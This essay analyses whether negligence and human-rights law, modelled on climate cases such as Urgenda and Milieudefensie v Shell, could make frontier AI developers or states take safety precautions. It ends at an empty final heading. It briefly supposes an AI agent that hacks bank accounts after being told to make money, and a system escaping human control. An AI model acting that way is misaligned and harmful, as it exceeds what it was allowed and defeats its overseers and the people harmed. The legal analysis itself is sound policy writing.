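# Could courts impose a duty of care on frontier AI developers?

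## What a duty of care is and why climate cases are the model

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm other people. A person or company owes it to anyone its conduct foreseeably endangers. For example, drivers owe it to pedestrians, and manufacturers owe it to the people who use their goods. The duty is part of tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract and lets an injured person sue for compensation or a court order.

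Since 2015 claimants have tried to extend this old idea to climate change. In that year a court in The Hague held that the Dutch state had acted negligently by aiming for too small a cut in greenhouse gas emissions. Lawyers in dozens of countries have since brought claims against governments, oil companies, utilities and other large emitters. *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026) counts more than 3,600 climate cases of every kind in 62 countries, over three quarters of them filed since 2015. Some courts have accepted that governments, and in principle companies, have an enforceable duty to reduce the danger. Whether the same reasoning could apply to the companies that build the most capable AI systems depends first on what a claimant has to prove.

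### The four parts of a negligence claim

Most tort claims over accidents are negligence claims, which have four parts: duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a mechanic refits a car's wheel and skips the final check on the wheel nuts. The wheel comes off on a main road and hits a cyclist. The mechanic owed the cyclist a duty of care, though the two had never met, because a loose wheel foreseeably endangers other road users. Skipping the check was a breach if a reasonable mechanic would have made it. To prove causation, the cyclist must show that the wheel would have stayed on if the mechanic had checked the nuts, which lawyers call the but-for test. If the wheel came off because of a hidden crack in the axle, the claim fails. The cyclist must also have suffered damage, here a broken leg. If the driver had felt a wobble and pulled over in time, the cyclist would have had no claim in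 negligence, even though the mechanic had been just as careless.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that releases a powerful general-purpose AI system without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it. Within months, a criminal uses the system to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage to property. On the paper's account of US law, the company would owe a duty of care even without a special statute or contract, because everyone owes reasonable care to those they foreseeably put at risk. The company would have breached that duty if a reasonable developer would have run the evaluation. Courts generally treat a departure from an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, so the fact that rival developers run such tests would count against the company.

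Causation is harder to prove. The claimant has to show that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have added safeguards or held the system back, and that the criminal could not have succeeded anyway, perhaps with another company's model. The criminal's own choice to cause harm can also defeat the claim, but US courts now tend to allow this only if the defendant could not have foreseen that choice. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that the developer is liable, but their example assumes what a real claimant would find hardest to prove, that the criminal would have failed without the system or against reasonably effective safeguards.

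The general duty covers physical injury and property damage. Duties about emotional or reputational harm are narrower, and harms such as election interference may give nobody a claim because they do not easily translate into physical injury or property damage.

The duty of care is distinct from the standard of care. A duty exists if the relationship between a developer and a particular person requires the developer to take care for that person's sake. The standard of care is how much care the duty requires in the circumstances, and falling short of it is a breach. Common practice in an industry is good evidence of the standard, but does not settle it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach, because a radio cost little compared with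 the cargo lost for lack of one. By the same reasoning, if every AI developer skipped a cheap and useful test, they could all be in breach.

A claimant can also persuade a court that a duty exists but fail to get the court to set a specific standard. In *Milieudefensie v Shell*, the appeal court in The Hague accepted that Shell has an obligation to limit its emissions, but declined to set a percentage by which it must cut them.

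### What a claimant can ask for, and from whom

The cyclist wants damages, or money to compensate for a broken leg. Someone who lives below a cracked dam can ask a court to make the owner repair it through an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it, often backed by a penalty. Climate claimants have sought both remedies. Setzer and Higham count at least 43 cases filed between 2015 and 2025 that seek damages from companies for their contribution to climate change, and they examine another 25 that try to make companies change their behaviour. Apart from an order against Shell that was overturned on appeal, neither group had produced an order to pay damages or change behaviour as of May 2026.

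Either kind of claimant could also sue under torts other than negligence. Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as health or safety. Polluting a town's river is a typical example. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. US courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are slow to add others. English law has an old rule about dangerous things that escape, from a case about a burst reservoir. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) argues that an escaped AI agent could fit the judge's description of something "likely to do mischief if it escapes".

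A claim against a state can rest on different law from a claim against a company. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state must act to protect people from harm, including by private companies, as well as refrain from harming them itself. Lawyers call this duty to protect a positive obligation. The Dutch litigation moved from tort to human rights on appeal. *Climate Litigation* (Preston, 2025) reports that the district court found negligence in 2015, while the appeal court in 2018 and the Supreme Court in 2019 relied on the rights to life and to private and family life.

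The Convention binds states, so a claimant cannot take a company to the European Court of Human Rights. A human-rights claim about AI would instead ask judges to make the government regulate developers. But claimants cited rulings against states in more than 70% of the 25 cases against companies that Setzer and Higham examined.

### How judges make new duties

Judges could rule on climate change without a statute about it because, in common-law countries such as England, the United States and New Zealand, judges made most of tort law themselves, case by case, and they extend it by analogy with earlier decisions. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal body backed by the Ministry of Justice, expects English courts to deal with AI in the same way. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the taskforce's July 2026 statement, gives an example of how far analogy can go. In *Begum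 v Maran* (2021), a shipbroker had sold a vessel for scrap, knowing that it would probably end up in the dangerous breaking yards of Bangladesh. The Court of Appeal thought it arguable that the broker owed a duty of care because it had created a source of danger. An AI developer is in a somewhat similar position, since much of the danger arises once someone else has the product. But "arguable" means only that the claim could proceed towards trial, and the taskforce thinks that successful claims of this type against AI developers would be rare.

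In civil-code countries such as the Netherlands and France, legislation sets out tort law, sometimes in one or two very general sentences. The Dutch code makes it a tort to breach the unwritten rules of proper conduct in society, and judges must work out what those rules require. Dutch courts have applied this provision to climate change.

### Frontier AI developers and the harms at issue

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, not one that only builds products on them. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among them. Their systems run on foundation models. A model is a complex mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Developers train a foundation model on an enormous body of data, including much of the text on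 the internet, and then improve it with further training. An older, narrow model could steer a car or diagnose a disease, but not both. A foundation model can write software, answer medical questions and increasingly work as an agent, a program that forms and carries out plans in the digital world. This breadth matters in court because, for almost any particular use, a developer can say it did not have that use in mind.

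Some of the harms at issue fit the law of negligence better than others, and injury to a user fits best. An example is *Raine v OpenAI*, a Californian case that *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes as ongoing. The claimants say that ChatGPT encouraged a teenager's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. OpenAI responds that the chatbot advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. Both sides will argue about cause and fault, but there is one victim, one obvious defendant and a written record of the conversations.

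When someone uses a model to commit a crime, as with the worm, there is a wrongdoer between the developer and the victim. When an AI agent does damage, there may be no human wrongdoer. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended.

Large-scale catastrophe is the harm least suited to a claim for compensation after the fact. Kierans and colleagues give as examples a system that escapes human control and a stolen model that speeds up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Such a danger can exist during training, before any release. The prospect of paying compensation also does little to deter a company from risking catastrophe, since it cannot pay more than it has, and a claimant who waits for the damage before suing is too late to prevent it.

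### Why emitters are the comparison

Nuclear power is arguably a closer match than climate change for a sudden catastrophe, and Kierans and colleagues draw that comparison at length. But nuclear liability in the United States rests on a statute, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the industry must pay. Climate claimants mostly had no liability statute written for their problem, so they had to persuade judges that general rules already covered a danger that legislatures had failed to address. Anyone who sues an AI developer over safety today is in much the same position.

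In *Litigating the Climate Emergency*, Rodríguez-Garavito attributes the growth in human-rights suits over climate change to governments' reluctance to take urgent measures. His database contains 19 such cases from before 2015 and 148 from 2015 through 2021. On AI, Ramakrishnan calls the rules for developing and releasing foundation models "anemic". That is truer of the United States than of Europe, where the EU's AI Act places obligations on developers of models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to fall into this category if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. But the EU abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in early 2025.

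The harms are also alike in some ways. No single emitter causes a flood, and an AI accident may involve the company that trained the model, another that adapted it, a third that built it into a product, and the user. Most of an oil company's contribution to warming comes from customers burning what it sells, and most of the good and harm from a developer's model comes from other people using it. In both fields, the damage can occur in another country, years after the decision that led to it.

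AI cases differ from climate cases in ways that both help and hurt claimants. Greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, so every large emitter adds a little to every climate harm. A harmful AI output usually comes from one model, which should make the defendant easier to identify if the victim can find out which model it was. However, Rodríguez-Garavito shows that climate claimants asked judges to hold governments to goals that those governments had accepted and scientists had quantified. AI claimants have no comparable figure to cite, because no treaty sets how much risk a developer may take.

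The main climate decisions up to early 2026 were these:

- June 2015, *Urgenda*: The Hague District Court orders the Dutch state to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by 2020.
- December 2019, *Urgenda*: the Dutch Supreme Court upholds the order on human-rights grounds.
- March 2021, *Neubauer*: Germany's Constitutional Court faults the national climate law for leaving cuts after 2030 too vague.
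- May 2021, *Milieudefensie v Shell*: The Hague District Court orders Shell to cut emissions by 45% by 2030.
- February 2024, *Smith v Fonterra*: New Zealand's Supreme Court lets a tort claim against large emitters go forward to trial.
- April 2024, *KlimaSeniorinnen*: the European Court of Human Rights finds that Switzerland has done too little to protect people from climate change.
- August 2024, *Do-Hyun Kim*: South Korea's Constitutional Court requires targets for 2031 to 2049.
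- November 2024, *Milieudefensie v Shell*: the appeal court sets aside the 45% order.
- May 2025, *Lliuya v RWE*: a German appeal court rejects a Peruvian farmer's claim but accepts that an emitter can in principle be liable.
- January 2026, *Bonaire*: The Hague District Court finds that the Dutch state has violated the rights of people on a Caribbean island; the state has appealed.

Two weeks after the Shell appeal, Sir Geoffrey Vos discussed climate change and AI together in an Oxford lecture, *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (Vos, 2024). Vos was then Master of the Rolls, the second most senior judge in England and Wales. He took *KlimaSeniorinnen* and the Shell case as signs that people now assert rights against both states and international corporations, and concluded that AI and climate change "necessitate a re-think about the fundamental rights of humans".

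The lecture gives the comparison some authority, but it is of limited use to someone who wants to sue an AI developer over safety. Vos was worried about machines making decisions that ought to belong to people, such as whether to remove a child from its parents, and he did not discuss injury or catastrophe. He also doubted how much climate litigation had achieved. He said the Shell case showed that nobody had clearly defined how much climate damage is permissible, and he found it hard to see how citizens alone could hold companies and governments to the Paris Agreement. He suggested a new individual right or a more detailed treaty. The Jurisdiction Taskforce, which Vos chaired, was more confident about how current law handles ordinary injury. Its 2026 statement concluded that existing common-law doctrines should be enough to decide who is liable when AI causes harm.

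## How Dutch courts found that Shell owes a duty to the public

In 2018 Milieudefensie (the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth) and six other organisations sued Shell, asking a court to make it cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. No statute required any company to do that, so the claim relied on article 6:162 of the Dutch civil code, the provision on unwritten rules of proper social conduct. Dutch lawyers call these rules the social standard of care. The judges looked for their content in human rights, international guidelines for business and climate science. They could also have used an older Dutch test from a case about a hole in a café floor.

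### The cellar hatch test

In February 1961 a Coca-Cola delivery driver opened a cellar hatch in front of the toilets in an Amsterdam café. He stacked three crates of empty bottles beside the hole and went behind the bar to fetch more. A customer on his way to the toilet fell in and broke his leg. The first court blamed the customer, because anyone paying normal attention would have looked where he was stepping. The appeal court divided the blame equally. It reasoned that the driver should have expected some customers to be distracted, and that he could easily have blocked the hole with chairs, as the café's owner used to do.

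The Dutch Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) agreed with the appeal court in *Kelderluik* (1965). It named four things to weigh when someone creates a danger to careless people: how likely they are to be careless, how likely an accident then is, how serious it could be, and how burdensome precautions would be. *The Dutch 'Cellar Hatch' Judgment as a Landmark Case for Tort Law* calls the case "legendary" in Dutch law. The reasoning resembles that of the American tugboat case, but Dutch judges also ask how far the defendant should have allowed for other people's mistakes.

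The appeal court in the Shell case did not apply this test, because worldwide climate change differs somewhat from the local hazards for which judges normally use it. It instead applied the general standard of care. The factors it mentioned were the severity of the threat and the defendant's contribution to it and capacity to help combat it.

### The 2021 order

The Hague District Court ruled first, in May 2021. The English text of its judgment, Milieudefensie's *Verdict Climatecase Shell*, lists 14 factors the judges weighed. They include the size of Shell's emissions, their consequences for the Netherlands, the responsibility of states and the burden that emission cuts would place on the company.

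Human rights were one of the 14. The claimants could not invoke the right to life or the right to private and family life directly against a company, but the court considered the values behind these rights so important to society that they should also guide what private parties owe each other. Lawyers call this the indirect horizontal effect of human rights. *Urgenda* had already established that the two rights protect Dutch residents against dangerous climate change, so a company that ignored this danger could fall short of proper social conduct.

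The judges also used the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to interpret the standard of care. The Principles are not legally binding, but the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011. Under them, companies should avoid infringing human rights and should address any harm to those rights that they are involved in. The court concluded that a company has this responsibility even if states neglect theirs, and that obeying national law is not enough to meet it. It also concluded that the responsibility covers a company's whole value chain, including the people who use its products. This was important because about 85% of Shell's emissions were scope 3 emissions, most of which come from customers burning its fuel. The court held that it made no difference whether Shell had committed itself to the Principles, since their content was universally endorsed.

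The court ordered Shell to cut the emissions of its whole group by at least a net 45% by the end of 2030, compared with 2019. It based this figure on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, which describe how the world could limit warming to 1.5°C. On the typical path, global emissions fall by a net 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Shell had to achieve the cut for its own operations and make a serious effort to achieve it for its suppliers' and customers' emissions. The court let Shell choose its methods, which later helped the company on appeal.

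### Why the appeal court kept the duty and dropped the figure

The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) agreed with much of this. It held that companies which contribute significantly to climate change, and have the power to help combat it, must limit their emissions even where no regulation requires it. It expected more of Shell than of most companies because Shell had been a major seller of fossil fuels for over 100 years. Shell had also endorsed the Guiding Principles and similar guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

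Shell objected that climate policy is a matter for lawmakers, who had already chosen their methods. The European Union makes companies buy allowances for many of their emissions and requires large companies to plan for the transition away from fossil fuels, but it does not require each company to cut emissions by a set percentage. The court replied that neither the European nor the Dutch legislator had said that companies that follow these rules have no further duty, although the rules do influence what the duty requires.

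The claimants still lost on every point. A Dutch court can order someone to prevent a future breach only if a breach is threatened, and the judges saw no such threat for emissions from Shell's own operations and the energy it buys. Shell had set itself a target of halving these emissions between 2016 and 2030, equivalent to a 48% cut from 2019, which was more than the claimants wanted. By the end of 2023, it had already cut them by 31% from 2016. Shell had weakened its climate targets before, but the judges did not think that this alone showed it would do so again.

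The court could not use a global average to set a figure for the emissions of one company's customers. If a factory switches from another firm's coal to Shell's gas, Shell's scope 3 emissions rise, but the world's emissions may fall, because burning gas does less damage to the climate than burning coal. Shell does not sell coal, and many of its customers are in transport and buildings, where alternatives to fossil fuels take longer to introduce. A 45% global cut might therefore require more than 45% from some companies and less from others.

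The court also looked for a figure for oil and gas alone. Even in the claimants' own recalculation, the experts' estimates of the necessary cut by 2030 ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas. The International Energy Agency's projections also changed, from cuts of 35% for oil and 18% for gas in 2021 to 28% and 23% two years later. The claimants invoked the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty about a danger does not justify inaction. In the court's view, that principle covers doubt about how emissions affect the climate, but it does not allow a judge to ignore doubt about which standard applies to a private company.

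The court's additional reason was that other companies could take over any resales Shell gave up. Only about a third of Shell's reported scope 3 emissions came from oil and gas it had produced itself. The rest came from fuel it bought from other producers and resold. Since the 2021 order left the method open, Shell could have complied by reselling less. The producers would then have found another middleman, and the same fuel would have reached the same customers. Under Dutch law a claimant needs a sufficient interest in a claim, so the judges considered whether the order would change emissions, and found that the claimants had not shown that it would.

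On this point, Shell's economist pointed to Enron, a large energy trader that went bankrupt in 2001. The effect on the oil market lasted only a few months, which suggested that other traders had taken over its business. The claimants' experts answered that Shell also owns tankers, refineries and storage, which a competitor could not replace quickly. They cited research estimating that if the United States stopped issuing licences to extract fossil fuels, the world would consume 0.2 to 0.6 barrels less for each barrel left in the ground. The court did not dispute that limiting production can reduce emissions, but it thought other sellers could more easily make up for a sales limit on one company than for a production limit across a whole country. It also dismissed as too speculative the idea that an order would discourage other investors.

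The court rejected one of Shell's arguments about its customers, which was that they decide what to burn and Shell has no control over them. The court answered that Shell had set targets for its customers' emissions, which would make little sense if it had no influence on them.

### The Supreme Court hearing of May 2026

Both sides argued the case before the Dutch Supreme Court on 22 May 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *Dutch Supreme Court to decide Shell's duty to slash emissions* that the case was billed as the first in which a country's top court would consider a company's responsibility to curb emissions, although New Zealand's Supreme Court had already allowed a claim against emitters to go to trial.

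According to Milieudefensie's (2026) account of the hearing, the claimants' lawyer, Roger Cox, said that the appeal court had used a broad standard to find the duty, but had looked only for scientific consensus when it asked what the duty required. Cox called the two questions "two sides of the same normative coin". In a statement before the hearing, Milieudefensie (2026) argued that the court should have treated the scientific estimates as a range from which to choose a target, as the Dutch courts did in *Urgenda*.

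This argument has some force because the claimants had asked for 25% as a fallback, and the lowest estimates in their recalculation were higher than that for both oil and gas. But Shell disputed the recalculation, and the International Energy Agency's latest projection for gas was only 23%. The appeal court also objected to turning any forecast, however low, into a binding rule for one company.

Shell repeated that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). It also thinks a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive, as Alliance News reported in *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026).

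The parties will next exchange further written arguments, and the advocate general, an independent adviser to the court, will give an opinion. Roessingh, Hinse and van der Rijt (2026), in *Climate Change Regulation 2026*, expected the opinion in late 2026 or early 2027 and the judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. The case was still pending in mid-October, when Donovan (2026) wrote *Big Oil on Trial* for an unofficial website about Shell, and neither an opinion nor a judgment had appeared by early December 2026. The Supreme Court decides points of law and does not hear the evidence again, so even if the claimants win, it might only send the case back to an appeal court.

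Milieudefensie has started a second case, based on a remark in the appeal judgment that investing in new oil and gas fields may conflict with the standard of care. The remark was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind other courts. According to Roessingh and colleagues, Milieudefensie wants to stop Shell from producing oil and gas in fields it decided to develop after 1 January 2022, and from selling those fields. This makes the substitution argument harder for Shell to use, because it could not comply by reselling less fuel or by selling the fields to a competitor.

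### The same reasoning applied to an AI developer

Suppose a Dutch foundation sues a frontier AI developer. It asks the court to bar the company from releasing its next model until the developer has tested whether the model can help people make biological weapons and, if it can, added safeguards.

If the developer is American, the foundation first has to persuade a Dutch court to hear the case. The second Shell case may show how willing Dutch judges are to hear claims against foreign companies, since Shell has moved its headquarters to London. Roessingh and colleagues warn that if the court accepts Milieudefensie's arguments, the Netherlands could become a global centre for climate claims against companies. It may be easier to establish that Dutch law applies. In 2021 the district court said that Dutch law would apply to the interests of Dutch residents even without the special European rule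 for environmental damage.

The cellar hatch test suits this claim better than it suited the claim against Shell. A company that releases a dangerous model has created a particular hazard, and its severity depends partly on what other people do. It would not be enough for the developer to answer that users should have been more careful, because the driver in the 1965 café case had to allow for careless customers. The cost of precautions would also help the foundation, since testing a model for weapons knowledge costs little compared with an epidemic. A ban on training any new model would be far more burdensome. But judges would find it much harder to estimate how often a model will help someone start an epidemic than to imagine a distracted café customer. A person who builds a weapon also acts with malice, which the 1965 case did not involve.

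Human rights could guide the standard of care here too, since an epidemic threatens the right to life as much as a flood does. When the Court of Appeal decided the Shell case in 2024, it could cite earlier climate cases that made this connection: *Urgenda*, *KlimaSeniorinnen* and decisions from Pakistan, Colombia, Brazil, India and the US state of Montana. The foundation would have no such cases about AI and would have to argue from cases about other hazards.

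The Guiding Principles need the least adaptation to fit AI developers. They apply to companies of every size and in every sector, and they cover harm that a company is linked to through its customers. They are also very general, so a judge could use them to conclude that a developer must look for serious risks and try to reduce them, but not to decide which tests it must run.

Other documents partly fill this gap. Most frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if they find those capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter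 agree to write a framework, assess the most serious risks before release and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

A court could use these documents as the Court of Appeal used Shell's promises. A developer that publishes a plan to prevent misuse can hardly say that it has no influence over misuse. The code would have less weight against Meta, a leading developer that has rejected it. The district court held Shell to the Guiding Principles whether or not Shell had agreed to them because everyone endorsed them, and the code lacks that support. Under the appeal court's reasoning, complying with the AI Act would not end a developer's duty of care unless lawmakers had said so.

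The foundation does not need an equivalent of the 45% figure. The Court of Appeal struggled to divide a worldwide total among companies with different products and customers. A test before release requires no such division, and every developer can run one. Judges could still refuse to order one if experts disagreed about which test was good enough, so the foundation would do best to ask for precautions that appear both in the code and in rival companies' frameworks. But the defendant probably takes many of those precautions already, and then a court would see no threatened breach, just as the Court of Appeal saw none in Shell's own operations. To succeed, the foundation would need to find a precaution that experts agree on and that this developer is likely to skip.

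### Would a rival build it anyway?

An AI developer could also borrow Shell's substitution argument and say that if a court makes it hold back a model, a competitor will release a similar one. OpenAI has allowed for something like this in its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

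The argument is weak against the order that the foundation wants. Shell could have complied with the 2021 order by reselling less of other companies' oil. A frontier developer makes its own models, so an order against it is more like a limit on production. The Court of Appeal thought competitors could less easily make up for that kind of limit. If the developer adds safeguards and keeps the model on sale, the order also changes what most of its users can do, whatever its rivals decide. The exceptions are users who switch to another model to avoid the safeguards, and they may include some of the most dangerous people.

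If the foundation asked the court to stop the release altogether, the developer's argument would be much stronger, especially if competitors had equally capable models or soon would. The foundation would then have to show that the order made people safer. Oil claimants lost even though they had an estimate of how far consumption falls when production does, and AI claimants have no comparable estimate. AI claimants could still argue that even a delay would help, because a few months might be enough to repair vulnerable software or prepare for a new kind of attack. Climate claimants could not make that argument about resold oil, which does the same damage whoever sells it.

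A developer might go further and claim that stopping a careful company would leave the market to careless ones. The Court of Appeal accepted a similar point, that more gas from Shell could mean less coal from others. But in that case both sides agreed that gas does less harm to the climate than coal. A developer would have to prove that its models are safer than those its customers would otherwise use.

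## Human-rights claims that make the state regulate

People who fear a dangerous product can sue their own government instead of the company that makes it. They argue that the state has failed to protect them and ask a court to make it regulate the company. In Europe they can rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries. Article 2 protects the right to life, and Article 8 protects private and family life and the home. Both create positive obligations, so a state can violate either one by doing too little.

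### The Istanbul rubbish tip

The European Court of Human Rights developed this duty for local hazards years before it heard a climate case. *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) concerned a slum beside a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul. In May 1991 an expert report warned the authorities that methane from the rotting waste could explode. They did not vent the gas, and in April 1993 an explosion buried about ten homes under the rubbish. Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who brought the case. Turkey argued that he had built his house there illegally. The Court still found a violation of the right to life, because the authorities knew or ought to have known that residents faced a real and immediate risk and could have afforded a gas-extraction system.

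Public bodies were responsible for that tip, but the duty also covers private industry. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) summarises what the court's earlier decisions require. A state must have and enforce rules that suit each dangerous activity and its level of risk. The rules must govern licensing, operation, security and supervision, and must oblige everyone involved to take practical steps to protect the public. The state cannot wait for an accident before it acts, because the duty covers risks as well as damage already done.

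### How Dutch courts applied the duty to climate change

*Urgenda* was the first case to turn this duty into an order to cut emissions. In 2015 the district court thought that Urgenda, a foundation, could not rely on the Convention because it could not itself be a victim of a violation, so the court used negligence and the cellar hatch test. The appeal court disagreed in 2018 because Dutch law lets a foundation sue on behalf of people with similar interests, and the residents whom Urgenda represented could rely on Articles 2 and 8.

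In the final judgment in *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held that a "real and immediate" risk under the European Convention on Human Rights is one that is genuine and directly threatens the people concerned, even if it will not materialise soon. The state had accepted the climate science but argued that a worldwide danger was too general for the Convention to apply. The court found that a rise in sea level that could make part of the country uninhabitable decades from now was enough, even though nobody could name the future victims. A state that knows of such a risk must take suitable measures, but it does not have to guarantee success or accept a disproportionate burden.

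The state also argued that Dutch emissions were too small to matter, which lawyers call the "drop in the ocean" defence. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands rejected this because every country could make the same argument, and then none would have to act. Under the UN climate convention and general international law, each country is responsible for its own part of a shared harm. The court added that the world can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide before it passes a given temperature, so every tonne avoided leaves more room.

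The appeal court had already dealt with two versions of the substitution argument. The state warned that companies would move production abroad, but it offered no adequate evidence. It also said that Dutch cuts would free up emission allowances for other EU countries, but the judges refused to assume that those countries would do less than the Netherlands. Six years later, in the Shell case, the same court put the burden of proof on the claimants.

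The remaining question was how much the state had to do. The Supreme Court accepted that this is normally for politicians, and that judges can set a minimum only in "clear-cut cases". Several facts made this one clear-cut:

- In 2007 the UN's climate science body had published a scenario in which developed countries cut their emissions by 25% to 40% between 1990 and 2020. Governments endorsed that range at one climate conference after another.
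- The Dutch government had itself aimed for 30% until 2011. It then adopted the EU's joint target of 20% without explaining why the lower figure was still safe.
- The government planned a 49% cut by 2030. A straight line towards that goal would have passed through 28% in 2020.

The court chose 25%, the bottom of the range. At the time of the 2018 appeal, forecasters expected a cut of about 23%, so the dispute was over a few percentage points. The order also left the state free to choose its methods. Dutch judges cannot tell parliament to pass a law with particular contents, but they can order the government to achieve a result, even if that requires new laws. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* lists the order as implemented.

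### What the European Court requires of states

In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights held in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that Article 8 gives people a right to effective state protection from serious harm that climate change does to their lives, health and quality of life. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members brought the case, but the Court accepted only the association's claim.

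States have little discretion over whether to fight climate change and how ambitious their goals should be, but wide discretion over how to reach them. The Court wants the goals in binding national rules. When it reviews a state's record, it will consider whether the authorities have:

- set a date for carbon neutrality and a carbon budget up to that date, or an equivalent way to quantify future emissions;
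- set interim targets that can lead to the final one;
- produced evidence that they are meeting the targets;
- kept the targets up to date with the best available evidence;
- acted in good time and consistently when they make and apply the rules.

The Court looks at the whole record, so failure on one point is not always a violation, but Switzerland failed on several. Its law required a 20% cut in emissions by 2020, although its government had noted in 2009 that industrialised countries needed to cut theirs by 25% to 40%. Switzerland cut its emissions by only about 11% on average between 2013 and 2020, and it had never quantified how much it could still emit.

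Switzerland also used the "drop in the ocean" defence. The Court replied that human-rights claims against states do not use the but-for test. It is enough that the state failed to take reasonable measures that could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". This rule comes from outside climate law. One of the precedents the Court cited, *O'Keeffe v Ireland*, was about the sexual abuse of a child at school.

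In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the request of the UN General Assembly. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*, the court concluded that states must act with "due diligence", which includes regulating private companies. The opinion defines this as a duty of conduct. A state must use all means reasonably available to prevent harm, but does not breach the duty just because harm occurs. It must assess risks, take account of scientific information and international standards, enforce its rules and, where necessary, take precautions before the science is certain. Richer and more capable states must do more.

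The judges took part of this definition from their 2007 ruling on the Bosnian genocide, so due diligence is not purely an environmental idea. But they called the standard for climate change "stringent" because the risk is "indisputably established". An advisory opinion is also not binding, and Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) points out that this one creates no direct obligations for businesses. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had gone further three weeks earlier. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, the Inter-American Court found that companies have their own climate obligations and that states should pass laws requiring companies to carry out due diligence.

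### Illegal waste near Naples

A case from southern Italy may help AI claimants more than the climate rulings, because the science was less settled. For decades, criminal groups and others dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in an area of 90 municipalities around Naples and Caserta, home to about 2.9 million people. A parliamentary inquiry reported in 1996 that the authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988. It also cited local health data showing that cancer deaths had doubled in 35 municipalities. In 1997 an informer told a second inquiry that criminals were burying waste on a large scale, but the state kept the testimony secret until 2013. Later studies found high rates of several cancers and suggested a link to the waste, and researchers said this link needed urgent investigation.

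In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), a case about large-scale pollution, the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy had violated the right to life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The applicants had to show a "sufficiently serious, genuine, ascertainable and imminent risk", but did not have to prove that the pollution had made each of them ill. Doubt about the precise effects on any one person's health did not release the state from its duty. Blackstone Chambers, a group of London barristers, describes this as one of the first findings to apply Article 2 to large-scale pollution. The Court gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to adopt a comprehensive strategy and set up independent monitoring and a public information platform.

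But the Court rejected applicants who could not show that they or their relatives had lived in the affected area. It also rejected the associations that had joined the case, because the rule that let the Swiss association sue applies only to climate change.

### What an AI claimant would have to show

Suppose residents of a European country fear that a frontier model will help someone make a biological weapon. They sue their government to make it require independent tests before any developer offers a new model there. If they won, the requirement would cover every developer in that market, so no company could object that its competitors there were exempt.

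These claimants should probably rely on the Istanbul and Naples cases more than on *KlimaSeniorinnen*. The European Court of Human Rights treated climate change as a special problem because emissions come from countless ordinary activities rather than a single installation. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could inspect and license them much as it would a chemical plant.

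The claimants would need evidence of a serious and genuine risk to life, and some of the best evidence comes from developers. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The claimants would also have to show that the government knew or ought to have known about the risk. That would be easy in the United Kingdom, where the government's own AI Security Institute tests frontier models.

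It would be harder to show that the risk is imminent. The Dutch Supreme Court accepted a danger that was decades away, but the European Court usually expects the threat in right-to-life claims to be close in both place and time. Öneryıldız lived next to the tip, and the successful Italian applicants lived in an area the government had mapped. Someone who fears an engineered epidemic is in no more danger than anyone else in the country. Article 8 can cover a less immediate risk, but it too requires a close link between the danger and the applicant's own life.

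Causation should be easier to prove than in a negligence claim against the developer, because the claimants would only need to show that a testing requirement had a real prospect of reducing the danger.

### How the government would answer

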